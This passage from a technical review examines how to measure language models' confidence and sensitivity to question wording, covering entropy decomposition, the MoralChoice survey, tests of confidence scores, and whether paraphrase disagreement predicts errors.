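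For example, suppose six wordings get "yes" 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 times out of five. These counts give no evidence that wording matters, even though the majority answer is "yes" for three wordings and "no" for the other three. The measured disagreement is 0.11 bits, and shuffling the answers among the wordings gives 0.14 on average. If the counts were 5, 5, 4, 1, 0 and 0, disagreement would be 0.76 bits, and only about 3 shuffles in 100,000 would match it.

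Subtracting the shuffled average removes the false disagreement when wording has no effect, whatever the output distribution. When wording has a strong effect, the subtraction removes slightly too much. If the *Seinfeld* model reversed its answer on three of six wordings and each wording were sampled five times, the expected disagreement would be 0.83 bits before subtraction and 0.69 bits after it. The true value is 0.71 bits.

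A shuffling test can't give strong evidence from a very small sample. With two wordings and three samples of each, even a complete reversal would occur in 10% of shuffles. Five samples of each would reduce that to 0.8%. When there are many questions, the tester can shuffle the answers within each question and test the average disagreement across all questions.

Another option is to count agreements between pairs of samples, as Bellibatlu and colleagues do. This gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that two separate samples match, even with few samples. In the *Seinfeld* case, rewording lowers agreement by 81 percentage points, from 90.5% to 9.5%. This figure isn't in bits and can't be used in the sum for pooled entropy, but it is a useful check. A model that rarely agrees with itself has little agreement to lose, so Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the loss for any judge that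 agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

### What each confidence measure captures

| Measure | What it captures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model was to write this exact answer | Token probabilities |
| Sampled agreement | How often repeated answers to one wording match | Answers only |
| Semantic entropy | How widely the meanings of repeated answers vary | Answers and a way to group them; some versions also use token probabilities |
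| The model's judgement of its own answer | The probability of "True" when a tester shows the model its answer and asks if it is true | Token probabilities for a follow-up question |
| Stated confidence | The number or phrase the model gives when asked how sure it is | Answers only |

Token probability needs only one answer, but it divides confidence between different ways of saying the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Sampled agreement and semantic entropy avoid this by grouping answers by meaning, but need more samples. They are also better suited to comparing wordings of a question, because the same samples can be used to estimate the whole output distribution.

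Arana and colleagues found that entropy over extracted answers predicted errors about as well as semantic entropy. The two measures were almost the same calculation, because the answers in their tasks were numbers, option letters or pass/fail results, and their version of semantic entropy grouped these by exact match. The finding therefore doesn't show that grouping by meaning is unnecessary for free text.

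Asking a model to judge its own answer or state its confidence requires a second prompt, whose wording can also affect the result. Xia and colleagues asked for stated confidence in seven ways, for instance as a percentage, as a number from 0 to 10, or as a phrase such as "Highly Likely". Varying this request changed the scores more than varying the instruction for answering the question did. A tester should therefore keep the request for confidence fixed while changing the wording of the question.

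### Testing the confidence scores themselves

A confidence score can be well calibrated without depending on the answer. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. One scoring method used only each question's difficulty, so it gave right and wrong answers to the same question identical scores. Its average calibration error was still only 0.01, and its AUROC, the chance that it ranked a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one, was 0.83.

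They therefore propose three more tests:

- Robustness measures how little the score changes when the instruction changes but the answer doesn't. The researchers used ten instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", with greedy decoding. They subtracted the average standard deviation of the scores from 1.
- Stability measures how little the score changes between answers with the same meaning. It uses the same formula on the largest group among ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7.
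- Sensitivity measures how much the score changes when the meaning of the answer does. It compares the average gap in scores between the largest and smallest groups of answers with the average gap inside the largest group.

The study covered 10 scoring methods and 11 models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o families, using 1,000 test questions from each of four factual datasets. The table shows results averaged over the models, given as a range across the datasets.

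| Method | What the score uses | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | Token probabilities of the answer | 0.94–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.16–0.20 |
| Platt scaling | Sequence likelihood, rescaled to fit training data | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Boosted probability | Token probabilities, adjusted for dominant tokens | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.01–0.07 |
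| P(True) | The model's judgement of its own answer | 0.93–0.95 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Stated confidence | The number the model writes | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.03–0.08 |
| P(IK), for "I know" | Internal state at the end of the question | 0.96–0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| SAPLMA | Internal state at the end of the answer | 0.86–0.92 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.10–0.23 |
| Attention score | Attention inside the network | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.02–0.05 |
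| Hidden score | Internal states | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.02–0.04 |
| Calib1 | A separate model trained to predict correctness | 0.98–0.99 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.06–0.07 |

Most methods scored high on robustness and stability but low on sensitivity. The attention score was among the best calibrated, with an average error of 0.02 to 0.05, yet it hardly changed when the answer did. Larger models did slightly better on the three tests, but not reliably. The researchers could test only five methods on GPT-4o because its internal states aren't public, and the pattern was similar.

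The robustness and stability figures look better than they are. Scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the worst possible result on either test is 0.5, not 0. In one example, Qwen-14B gave the correct answer, "the anode", under all ten instructions, but P(True) was 1.00 for five of them and 0.00 for the other five. P(True) therefore had a robustness of 0.5 on that question, the lowest possible. A method can also do well on both tests by giving nearly the same score to everything.

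Low sensitivity is appropriate when a model finds two answers equally likely, because it should then have the same confidence in both. Low sensitivity is more worrying when one answer is right and the other is wrong. In those cases, the average sensitivity of P(True) rose from 0.23 to 0.35 and that of SAPLMA from 0.17 to 0.27, but that of stated confidence rose only from 0.08 to 0.09. High sensitivity can also come from noise, since a random score in the simulation reached a sensitivity of 0.18 with a stability of only 0.72.

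Xia and colleagues left out sampled agreement and semantic entropy because their tests already compare several sampled answers, so their results don't show whether those two measures would do better.

### Why confidence can stay steady while the answer changes

For each question in the robustness test, Xia and colleagues kept only the instructions that led to the same answer as the default one. This removed 12% of instructions on TriviaQA and 36% on PopQA. A robustness of 0.99 therefore shows only that confidence was steady when the answer was steady. The excluded cases are themselves evidence of sensitivity to wording, because the answer changed when only the instruction did.

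Some confidence scores don't depend on the sampled answer. P(IK), for example, uses the model's internal state before it has written anything to estimate whether it will answer correctly, so every sampled answer to a prompt gets the same score. Such a score may be a good guide to a question's difficulty, but it can't be used to choose between answers to the same prompt.

Scores that do use the answer can also stay steady when the answer changes, because they usually describe whichever answer the model has just given. This is why the measure that Matta and colleagues computed doesn't show the *Seinfeld* model's reversal. To detect it, the tester has to follow one answer across all the wordings, either by looking up the token probabilities of the same answers under every wording or by sorting the samples from every wording into a single list of meanings.

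### How consistency scores compare with users' judgements

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, tested whether automatic scores match people's judgments of consistency. Three small open models generated ten responses to each of 100 prompts. Half the prompts were questions about short stories, and half were real requests from a chatbot service. The researchers recruited 2,976 people to rate, on a six-point scale, how similar pairs of responses were in meaning. At least five people rated each pair. The researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings for each pair and averaged the rest.

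The best existing method was the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each response into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Its scores for how well each response matched the others correlated at 0.80 with the human ratings. A combination of 16 scores based on token probabilities did about as well, at 0.82, without needing repeated samples, although it had the advantage of training on some of the ratings. Both correlated with the ratings more strongly than semantic entropy did.

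This seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Raj and colleagues that entropy over groups of answers tracked human judgements best. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Semantic entropy treats two answers as either the same or different, which suits short factual answers, while Wu and colleagues asked for degrees of similarity, often between longer responses. Automatic similarity scores were also less reliable on the real requests than on the story questions. For Llama, the Universal Sentence Encoder's correlation with ratings of individual pairs was 0.70 on the real requests, compared with 0.91 on the story questions.

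People's similarity ratings aren't the right standard for every test, because two long responses can be similar overall and still give opposite answers to the question. This study also had people compare only responses generated by repeating the same prompt, so it doesn't show how well the scores detect changes caused by rewording. A tester could check that by asking people whether answers to different wordings agree on the point in question.

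## What the joint pattern says about a model's decisions

If a model is certain under each wording but gives different answers to different wordings, something in the wording is determining its answer. The two measures don't identify what that is, or show whether the model has any preference between the options. Scherrer and colleagues found such models hard to interpret in their 2023 moral survey, MoralChoice, because the models seem to hold definite beliefs that change with the form of the question.

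### The MoralChoice survey

Each MoralChoice scenario describes a situation and two possible actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. The researchers kept a scenario in this set only if most of its three annotators agreed that it was clear-cut. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, both actions have a serious drawback. One asks whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. (The paper gives a total of 1,767 scenarios, but the two sets add up to 1,367.)

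The survey covered 28 models from seven companies, ranging from a Google model with 80 million parameters to GPT-4. It used three question templates. In "A/B", the model chose a letter. In "Repeat", it copied out its chosen action. In "Compare", it answered yes or no to whether it preferred one action over the other. Each template presented the actions in both orders, which made six wordings. The researchers sampled each wording at temperature 1, five times for low-ambiguity scenarios and ten times for high-ambiguity ones.

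A model counted as uncertain if its QF-E (within-wording uncertainty) was above 0.7, roughly the entropy of an 80/20 split. It counted as inconsistent if its QF-C (one minus between-wording disagreement) was below 0.6.

Most models favoured the commonsense action in low-ambiguity scenarios. The exceptions often involved sport and games. For example, at least seven models strongly favoured faking a foul in basketball. In high-ambiguity scenarios, most models' pooled answers showed high uncertainty, but seven models, most of them large, usually leaned clearly towards one action.

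The researchers plotted consistency against certainty and found that most models were certain, whether or not they were consistent. Six of the smallest models had high pooled entropy even when the right action was obvious. Three of these, from OpenAI, were certain but sensitive to wording, while the other three, from Google and BigScience, were uncertain but consistent.

### What the ceiling leaves of the finding

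The 1-bit ceiling on the sum of the two measures also applies to their averages over many scenarios. A model past the inconsistency threshold therefore has a QF-E of at most 0.6, which counts as certain, so no model can be both inconsistent and uncertain. In this scheme, every inconsistent model is certain and every uncertain model is consistent, so adding the second label gives no extra information.

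The diagnosis of the six small models still holds, because all six had high pooled entropy and the ceiling doesn't determine how that entropy divides between the two parts. For the OpenAI models, much of it came from disagreement between wordings, while for the Google and BigScience models it came mostly from variation under each wording. The OpenAI models' disagreement was also large in absolute terms. It averaged 0.4 bits, as much as a complete reversal on 40% of scenarios would produce.

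Small samples don't explain this result. With five answers to each of six wordings, a model choosing between two answers at random would show about 0.14 bits of false disagreement, well below 0.4 bits.

The handling of missing answers may also have introduced error. If a model gave no valid answer to a wording, Scherrer and colleagues recorded a 50/50 split. Suppose a model always chooses the same action under four wordings and refuses to answer the other two. The rule gives it a QF-E of 0.33 bits and a disagreement of 0.32 bits, even though all its valid answers agree. When a model's valid answers all agree, the rule can create at most 0.32 bits of disagreement, so it can't push such a model past the threshold on its own. But it records refusing to choose the same way as choosing at random. This matters most for the models that refused most often on the high-ambiguity scenarios, including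 two of the three small OpenAI models.

### A model that always picks the first option

In one MoralChoice scenario, a friend with a gambling addiction is about to lose all their money. You can let them gamble or freeze their account. Suppose a model always picks whichever option is listed first.

| What counts as the answer | "Let them gamble" listed first | "Freeze the account" listed first | Within-wording uncertainty | Between-wording disagreement | QF-C |
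|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action | Always "let them gamble" | Always "freeze the account" | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| The position | Always first | Always first | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 |

The model always chooses the option in the same position, so its choice of action reverses whenever the options are swapped. A tester who used only one order would conclude that the model strongly favors letting friends gamble.

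Using both orders corrects that mistake, but the pooled answers are then split 50/50, which can be mistaken for indecision even though the model is confident under each order.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) measured the share of scenarios in which a model chose the same action when the order of the two options was swapped. A model that always chooses "A" scores 0, and one that always chooses the same action scores 1. Random answers would average 0.5, so a score well below 0.5 suggests that the model is choosing by position or letter rather than at random.

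A 50/50 split in the pooled results doesn't show that the model lacks a preference either. Suppose that, based on content alone, a model would choose to freeze the account 88% of the time, which is a log-odds of 2. Suppose also that position adds 8 to the log-odds when that option comes first and subtracts 8 when it comes second. The model then freezes the account more than 99.9% of the time when the option comes first and 0.2% of the time when it comes second. Pooling the two orders gives 50.1%, which almost completely hides the preference.

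The survey found that most models were uncertain about ambiguous scenarios. It pooled answers across wordings, so some of that apparent uncertainty may come from models changing their answers when the wording changed.

### Four explanations and how to test them

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no preference about the content | Have it rate each action separately and state a decision in its own words | The ratings are nearly equal, and the free-text answers are split or don't choose |
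| A response habit hides a preference | Run the same tests, and vary order, labels and answer words independently | Ratings and free text favour one action, while forced choices follow a position, label or word |
| The model misunderstood the instruction | Use the same format for questions with obvious answers, then clarify the instruction | The model fails the obvious questions but improves with a clearer instruction |
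| The wordings differ in meaning | Have people compare the wordings without seeing the model's answers | People see a difference, or answer the wordings differently themselves |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model. For example, a response habit may determine the answer to one question, where the model has no preference, and override a weak preference on another.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran several of these tests on ten recent models, using 20 well-known moral dilemmas and 1.35 million prompts. The models rated both courses of action in each dilemma separately, on different scales and in different wordings. The difference between the two ratings gave a stance from −1 to 1. A model's stance typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent rating questions, while response habits shifted yes/no answers by up to 0.91.

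In another test, the models stated a decision in their own words and a separate model classified it. Two families of classifier both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the responses and never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. For the typical model, the free-text decisions correlated at 0.87 with the ratings. This is good evidence that most of these models had a stable leaning on these dilemmas, even when their yes/no answers did not show it. But the dilemmas are famous and may have appeared in the training data, so the leanings may be less stable on unfamiliar ones.

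To connect the two kinds of answer, Huang fitted this equation:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's stance and m is the strength of the response habit. When s is small, the model switches abruptly from one action to the other as its stance changes. The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, and the sign depends on whether the habit favours the action under that wording.

Suppose m is 0.3 and s is 0.1. If the stance on a dilemma is 0.05, almost a tie, the model chooses the action 97% of the time under one wording and 8% under the other. If the stance is 0.6, it chooses the action over 99.9% of the time under the first wording and 95% under the second. The habit reverses the answer to the first dilemma but barely affects the answer to the second. If reversals occur only where the ratings are nearly equal, the model probably had little preference to override. If they also occur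 where the ratings differ widely, the habit is hiding a real preference.

Identifying the habit requires changing one feature at a time. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to choose an action when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no", although some of its data were missing. A bias against the word "yes" accounted for 70 points, and the word's printed position accounted for the other 21. When Huang replaced the words with neutral labels, the model showed no clear tendency to reject what the question proposed.

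OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern. With reasoning off, its yes/no answers had almost no net bias, but when it answered with the letters A or B, it favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled this tendency in the yes/no format. Reversing the question is therefore not enough to rule out a response habit.

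To check for misunderstanding, a tester can use low-ambiguity scenarios. The small OpenAI models in MoralChoice were sensitive to wording even in those, so the difficulty of the moral question can't fully explain the sensitivity. Scherrer and colleagues read the answers and found changes between option orders and between templates. They suggest that "Compare" questions were rarer in the models' training. A tester could investigate this by using all three templates to ask which of two numbers is larger. If a model fails only in "Compare", it probably has trouble with that template. If it chooses the first number every time, regardless of template, a response habit is more likely.

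The "Compare" template can also record a reversal when the answers are consistent. Someone who likes two actions equally should answer "no" when asked if they prefer the first to the second, and "no" again when the actions are swapped. The survey counts each "no" as a choice of the other action, so it records a complete reversal. "Approve" and "oppose" have a similar problem, because a person can do neither. Offering "neither" as an answer would show whether this is happening.

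### What averages over scenarios hide

MoralChoice plots one point for each model, averaged over hundreds of scenarios. Suppose a model completely reverses its answer between wordings on 35% of scenarios, answers at random under every wording on another 35%, and gives the same answer under every wording on the remaining 30%. Its average within-wording uncertainty and its average disagreement are both 0.35 bits. MoralChoice's thresholds would classify the model as certain and consistent, but it is both on only 30% of scenarios.

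A model with 0.35 bits of each on every scenario would appear at the same point. Its answers would depend partly on wording and partly on chance in every scenario, while the first model's would depend entirely on wording in some scenarios and not at all in others. A chart with one point per scenario would show the difference.

The choice of scenarios can also hide a response habit. Gemini 3 Flash had little average bias in Huang's yes/no tests, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. The fitted equation suggests it has strong but opposing habits of answering "no" and choosing the first option. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, also had little average bias, but 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. Its low bias is much better evidence of robustness, because a habit would have had many chances to change its answers.

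### Later tests of moral consistency

*SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 50,000 moral questions, made by paraphrasing 10,000 originals. For each answer, a language model wrote a "rule of thumb", a short moral principle that the answer seemed to follow. The SaGE score is based on how similar these rules are across paraphrases of the same question. The highest score was 0.681, which the researchers take as evidence that even the best models were morally inconsistent.

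The 0.681 score is hard to interpret. Identical rules would not score 1 under the formula as printed, so it can't be read as 68.1% of the maximum. The rule-writing model may also describe the same view in two ways. The method compares only one answer per paraphrase, so it can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between samples.

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) asked 19 models, in 107 languages, whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. The questions listed the two groups in both orders. The paraphrasing test used two Llama 3 models, 14 languages and five versions of the prompt. At least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9% of cases. Coin-flipping would produce that much agreement 37.5% of the time, so the models responded to the content, but many answers also depended on the phrasing.

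GPT-4o Mini chose to save people over pets in every case, and Jin and colleagues criticise it for lacking the variety of human judgments. But the models ran at temperature 0, so even a slight preference for people could have produced this result.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) provides clearer evidence that repeatable verdicts can depend on presentation. The researchers gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. They took each model's most common verdict over three runs, then counted how often it changed after they altered the text or the instructions.

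| Model | Three repeats not unanimous | Minor edits | Change of narrator's point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved to system message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |

GPT-4.1 was the most repeatable of the four models, but moving its instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put them, changed 39% of its verdicts. The wording stayed the same, so a change in meaning is unlikely to explain the different verdicts.

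Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's comparison probably understates the effect of minor edits, which they conclude was no greater than that of repetition. The repeat column counts any disagreement among three runs, while the edit column compares one new run with the majority. If a model gives a stray verdict 2% of the time, about 6% of sets of three will disagree, but a single new run will differ from the majority only about 2% of the time. GPT-4.1's 7.3% is therefore well above what chance would produce.

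The last two columns also aren't directly comparable with the others, because they come from 100 texts chosen to give each of the four blame verdicts equal weight. The full set had more cases in which the other party was to blame, and those verdicts were the most stable.

A text retold from a different point of view may not be equivalent to the original, even if it keeps the core conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 altered texts of all kinds and agreed that every one kept it. But how people describe their own behaviour can be evidence about them, and a third-person account removes some of that evidence, so a change of verdict may be a reasonable response to different information.

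Within each model, conflicts whose verdicts varied more across repeats were also more likely to get a new verdict after an edit. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. But even where a model's verdicts hardly varied across repeats, the fitted chance of a new verdict after an edit was 15% to 25%.

### Do these answers reveal beliefs or preferences?

Scherrer and colleagues interpret stable choices as preferences that a model has encoded. Their best evidence is that four models from three companies (GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2) agreed closely on the ambiguous scenarios, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between any two. The researchers balanced the order of the actions, so a shared habit of choosing by position is unlikely to explain the agreement. They suggest that training on human preferences produced it, but they did not test that.

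Several later studies also found stable patterns. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found a consistent moral preference in 25 of 30 measurements of 15 models. In *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025), models from four families usually chose actions that reflected care or fairness, and seldom loyalty or sanctity. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tested six models with three new wordings. It found more bias against the people described than in their favour in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and wording, though the size of the difference varied. An overall tendency can therefore persist across rewordings even when individual answers change.

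A preference can also be specific to one model without matching anyone's views. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models for the probability that a traveller would choose each of 300 airports. The most likely destinations stayed much the same when the researchers repeated or paraphrased the request, but differed greatly between sizes of Llama. The researchers did not compare these answers with real travellers' choices.

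Some evidence for stable values comes only from repeating a question. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports both the consistency and the entropy of repeated answers, but the two move together by construction, so neither independently supports the other. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) uses Scherrer and colleagues' formula for pooled entropy, but applies it to six repeats of each question and calls the result consistency. A model that always picks the first option would pass both tests.

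The debate study's title reports that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their earlier answers. A habit of picking the first option or saying "yes" would not obviously have that effect. Evidence that connects survey answers to different behaviour is more informative than repeating the survey.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue instead that the form of the question helps create the judgment. When they gave models only the personal story, with no request for a verdict, the share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Many responses offered support and practical advice instead. They conclude that the instructions lead models to act as moral judges, and that this role isn't the models' stable default.

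The apparent conflict with Huang's finding that free text and ratings agree may arise because Huang told the models to state a decision, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva let them respond freely. When someone asks for help, a model could have a stable leaning and still not state it unless asked. Classification errors also inflate the difference between structured and free answers, since two people sorting the free responses into the five categories agreed on only 66% of them.

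Sensitivity to format doesn't by itself show that a model has no preferences. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that the order and wording of moral questions also affect people's judgments, and that it is unsettled whether the effects are larger in language models. Some changes of format also change the question. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, GPT-4o seldom chose actions reflecting sanctity from a list of six, but agreed with them fairly often when they appeared alone. A person could coherently do both by approving of an action but liking others more.

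The disagreement is partly about what counts as a preference. If a preference is a tendency to choose one action in a particular set-up, even the model that always picks the first option has preferences about actions whenever the order is fixed. If a preference has to follow the content, the choice must stay the same when only the order, labels or wording change, and it must change when the content changes in a relevant way. The ratings and free-text decisions in Huang's study come closer to this second standard than any single yes/no answer, but they don't settle whether the model believes anything the way a person does. Scherrer and colleagues chose hypothetical scenarios over questionnaires about the respondent's own traits partly because researchers dispute whether language models have agency.

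Even a choice that stays the same when the options are reordered may depend on something irrelevant, such as who is telling the story. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a model on moral arguments that the model scored itself. Reversing the options in ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% after. But in a separate test that told the same conflict from each party's perspective, the model sided with whoever was telling the story in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after.

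## Whether the two measures predict errors

A model's confidence under one wording partly predicts whether its answer will change under another. Uncertainty within a wording and disagreement between wordings both help predict errors, but neither can detect a wrong answer that the model gives with certainty under every wording.

### Does confidence predict sensitivity?

In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions. They put each question into 12 templates, some plain and others with additions such as a role for the model or an emotional appeal. They measured a question's sensitivity as the share of template pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, and confidence as the probability of the model's top option, averaged over the templates. In all three models, average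 confidence was highest on the least sensitive questions.

The 1-bit ceiling can't explain this pattern because it works against it. The sensitivity score also doesn't count switches between two wrong options, but that would probably weaken the pattern, since a model that switches between wrong options is unlikely to be confident.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that sensitivity is essentially a reflection of confidence, which goes further than their evidence. They compare averages, which can't show how many confident answers change with the wording. Their confidence score also requires running all 12 templates, and by then the tester already knows whether the answer changes, so a useful warning would have to come from a single wording.

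*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tests this with a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. Even after fine-tuning for consistency, the model changed its answer to 114 of 861 questions when the researchers paraphrased them. The entropy of a single response predicted these changes well. In 82% of comparisons, a question whose answer changed had higher entropy than one whose answer stayed the same. The result was nearly the same when the researchers excluded paraphrases that might have altered the medical meaning.

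When the researchers set aside the 20% of answers with the highest entropy, the rate of changes among the rest fell from 12.1% to 5.7%. But those remaining answers still included about 38% of all the changes. To get the rate down to 1.6%, the researchers had to set aside 79% of the answers.

Even if confidence and consistency are strongly correlated, a model can still give many answers that are certain yet sensitive to wording, because it may be confident in most of its answers. For example, it might be confident on 900 of 1,000 questions.

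| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes | Share that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 810 | 90 | 10% |
| Unsure | 40 | 60 | 60% |

An unsure answer is six times as likely to change as a confident one, and the correlation between confidence and stability is 0.42. But 90 of the 150 changes (60%) are on questions where the model was confident. So a model could show the correlations of 0.30 or more that Kang and colleagues found between confidence and consistency and still change many of its confident answers.

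Confidence may track sensitivity more closely than it tracks error. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) calculated four common uncertainty scores from a single prompt for 16 open models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of score and benchmark, the average score differed significantly (at the 5% level) between questions whose answers were stable across prompts and questions whose answers weren't. It differed significantly between right and wrong answers in only six.

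They summarise this as detecting consistency rather than correctness. But six of 12 is far more than chance would produce, and a significance test across models doesn't measure how well a score separates correct individual answers from incorrect ones.

### Why disagreement should predict errors

Suppose a question has one correct answer and a user picks one of its wordings at random. The chance of getting the correct answer equals that answer's probability in the pooled distribution, so it can't exceed the probability of the most common answer in the pool. The *Seinfeld* model's pooled distribution is 50% "yes" and 50% "no", so the model is right half the time, whichever answer is correct.

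Widely spread answers guarantee errors, but answers that mostly agree can still be wrong. If 95% of the answers in a pool are "yes" and the correct answer is "no", 95% of them are wrong.

The same limit applies to a single wording, so repeated sampling can also predict errors. But it can't detect errors that depend on the wording.

### Paraphrasing compared with resampling

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, compared the two approaches on trivia questions from TriviaQA and arithmetic problems from GSM8K. They calculated semantic entropy over three sets of five answers:

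- For paraphrases, GPT-5-nano reworded the question five times and the model answered each version once with greedy decoding.
- For resampling, the model answered the original question five times, at temperature 0.7 in the main results.
- For retraining, five copies of the model answered the original question once each. Each copy had its own small set of extra weights, which the researchers trained from a different random starting point.

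The paraphrase score is close to the disagreement between wordings, because greedy decoding gives only one answer per wording. The two aren't identical, because the researchers weighted each answer by the probability the model gave it, so wordings with less probable answers counted for less. The resampling score measures the uncertainty under one wording.

The table shows the AUROC of each score for predicting errors, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

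| Dataset | Model | Paraphrases | Resampling | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.499 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.636 | 0.498 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.598 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.383 | 0.500 |

On TriviaQA, paraphrasing predicted the errors of Google's Gemma 3 27B much better than resampling did, while resampling was slightly better for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Within the Gemma family, resampling was better for the 1-billion-parameter model, and paraphrasing was better for the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models. Taparia and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to phrasing becomes a more prominent cause of failure as models grow. They also report that neither score improved steadily with size, and the pattern comes from one model family on one dataset, so it is tentative.

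Temperature may account for part of the difference. At 0.7, a model that is already confident will give almost the same answer every time, so resampling produces little variation that could help predict errors. The difference might have been smaller at temperature 1.

#### When both scores are low or high

The researchers also sorted the TriviaQA questions into nine groups by whether each score was low, moderate or high. The model failed on 17% of questions where both scores were low and 83% where both were high. The failure rate rose steadily with each score, so it was between these extremes for the mixed groups, including questions where the model was certain yet sensitive to wording, with low resampling uncertainty and high disagreement across paraphrases. Disagreement across paraphrases is therefore a sign of a higher risk of error even when repeated answers agree.

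Taparia and colleagues add that calibration was worst where both scores were low, with an average gap of 0.635 between predicted and observed failure rates. They had to rescale the entropy scores to get the predicted rates. If 17% of these answers failed, the average predicted rate must have been at least 46% to produce that gap, even though these questions had the lowest uncertainty. The rescaling is a more likely cause of this than the model's behavior.

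#### Doubts about the grading

The paper gives two different rules for deciding whether an answer is correct. The main text uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the answer shares with the reference answer, and counts a score of 0.3 or more as correct. The appendix instead uses a separate language model to check whether the answer and the reference imply each other.

The choice of rule matters even for the paper's own example. Asked for Walter Matthau's first film, Gemma 3 27B consistently answered "The Gangster", but the reference answer was "The Kentuckian". The two titles share one word out of two, which gives a standard ROUGE-L score of 0.5. This answer would therefore count as correct under the rule in the main text but should count as wrong under the one in the appendix.

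ROUGE-L also penalises length. If the reference is a single number, a correct reply of six or more words scores below 0.3. This could explain the strange results on GSM8K, where the average gap between predicted and observed failure rates was at least 0.92 for the paraphrase scores. A gap that large is hard to produce unless nearly every answer got the same label. Either nearly all were labelled wrong, probably because the rule rejected correct solutions for being too long, or nearly all were labelled right, which left too few errors to rank.

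Either way, the GSM8K results are weak evidence about reasoning. Taparia and colleagues infer that mistakes in arithmetic come mostly from confident but faulty reasoning. The AUROCs of 0.334 and 0.383 for Gemma show that answers marked wrong tended to have lower uncertainty than those marked right, but this could come from the grading as easily as from the model.

#### Is it really ambiguity?

Taparia and colleagues call the paraphrase score "input ambiguity" and recommend asking a clarifying question when it is high. But a question can have a high score without being ambiguous. One of their examples, "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?", has a score of 0.72, but the composer, country and date leave only one reading, so a clarifying question wouldn't help.

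The paraphrase score can also miss ambiguity. If a question has two readings, a good paraphrase keeps both, and a model that always picks the same reading scores zero. To detect ambiguity, Hou and colleagues had to add clarifications that separate the readings. The paraphrase score measures sensitivity to wording, and calling it that makes its results easier to interpret.

Disagreement among the five retrained copies predicted errors on TriviaQA no better than chance. The researchers trained the extra weights for only one pass through the data, so the copies may have been too similar to disagree. The result doesn't show that gaps in a model's knowledge are unimportant.

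### Dividing a fixed number of samples

A tester who can collect only a few answers per question has to choose between sampling one wording repeatedly and sampling several wordings once or twice each. Cox and colleagues compared the two approaches, using variance instead of entropy to measure uncertainty.

Variance divides in the same way as entropy:

total variance = average variance under each wording + variance of the wordings' averages

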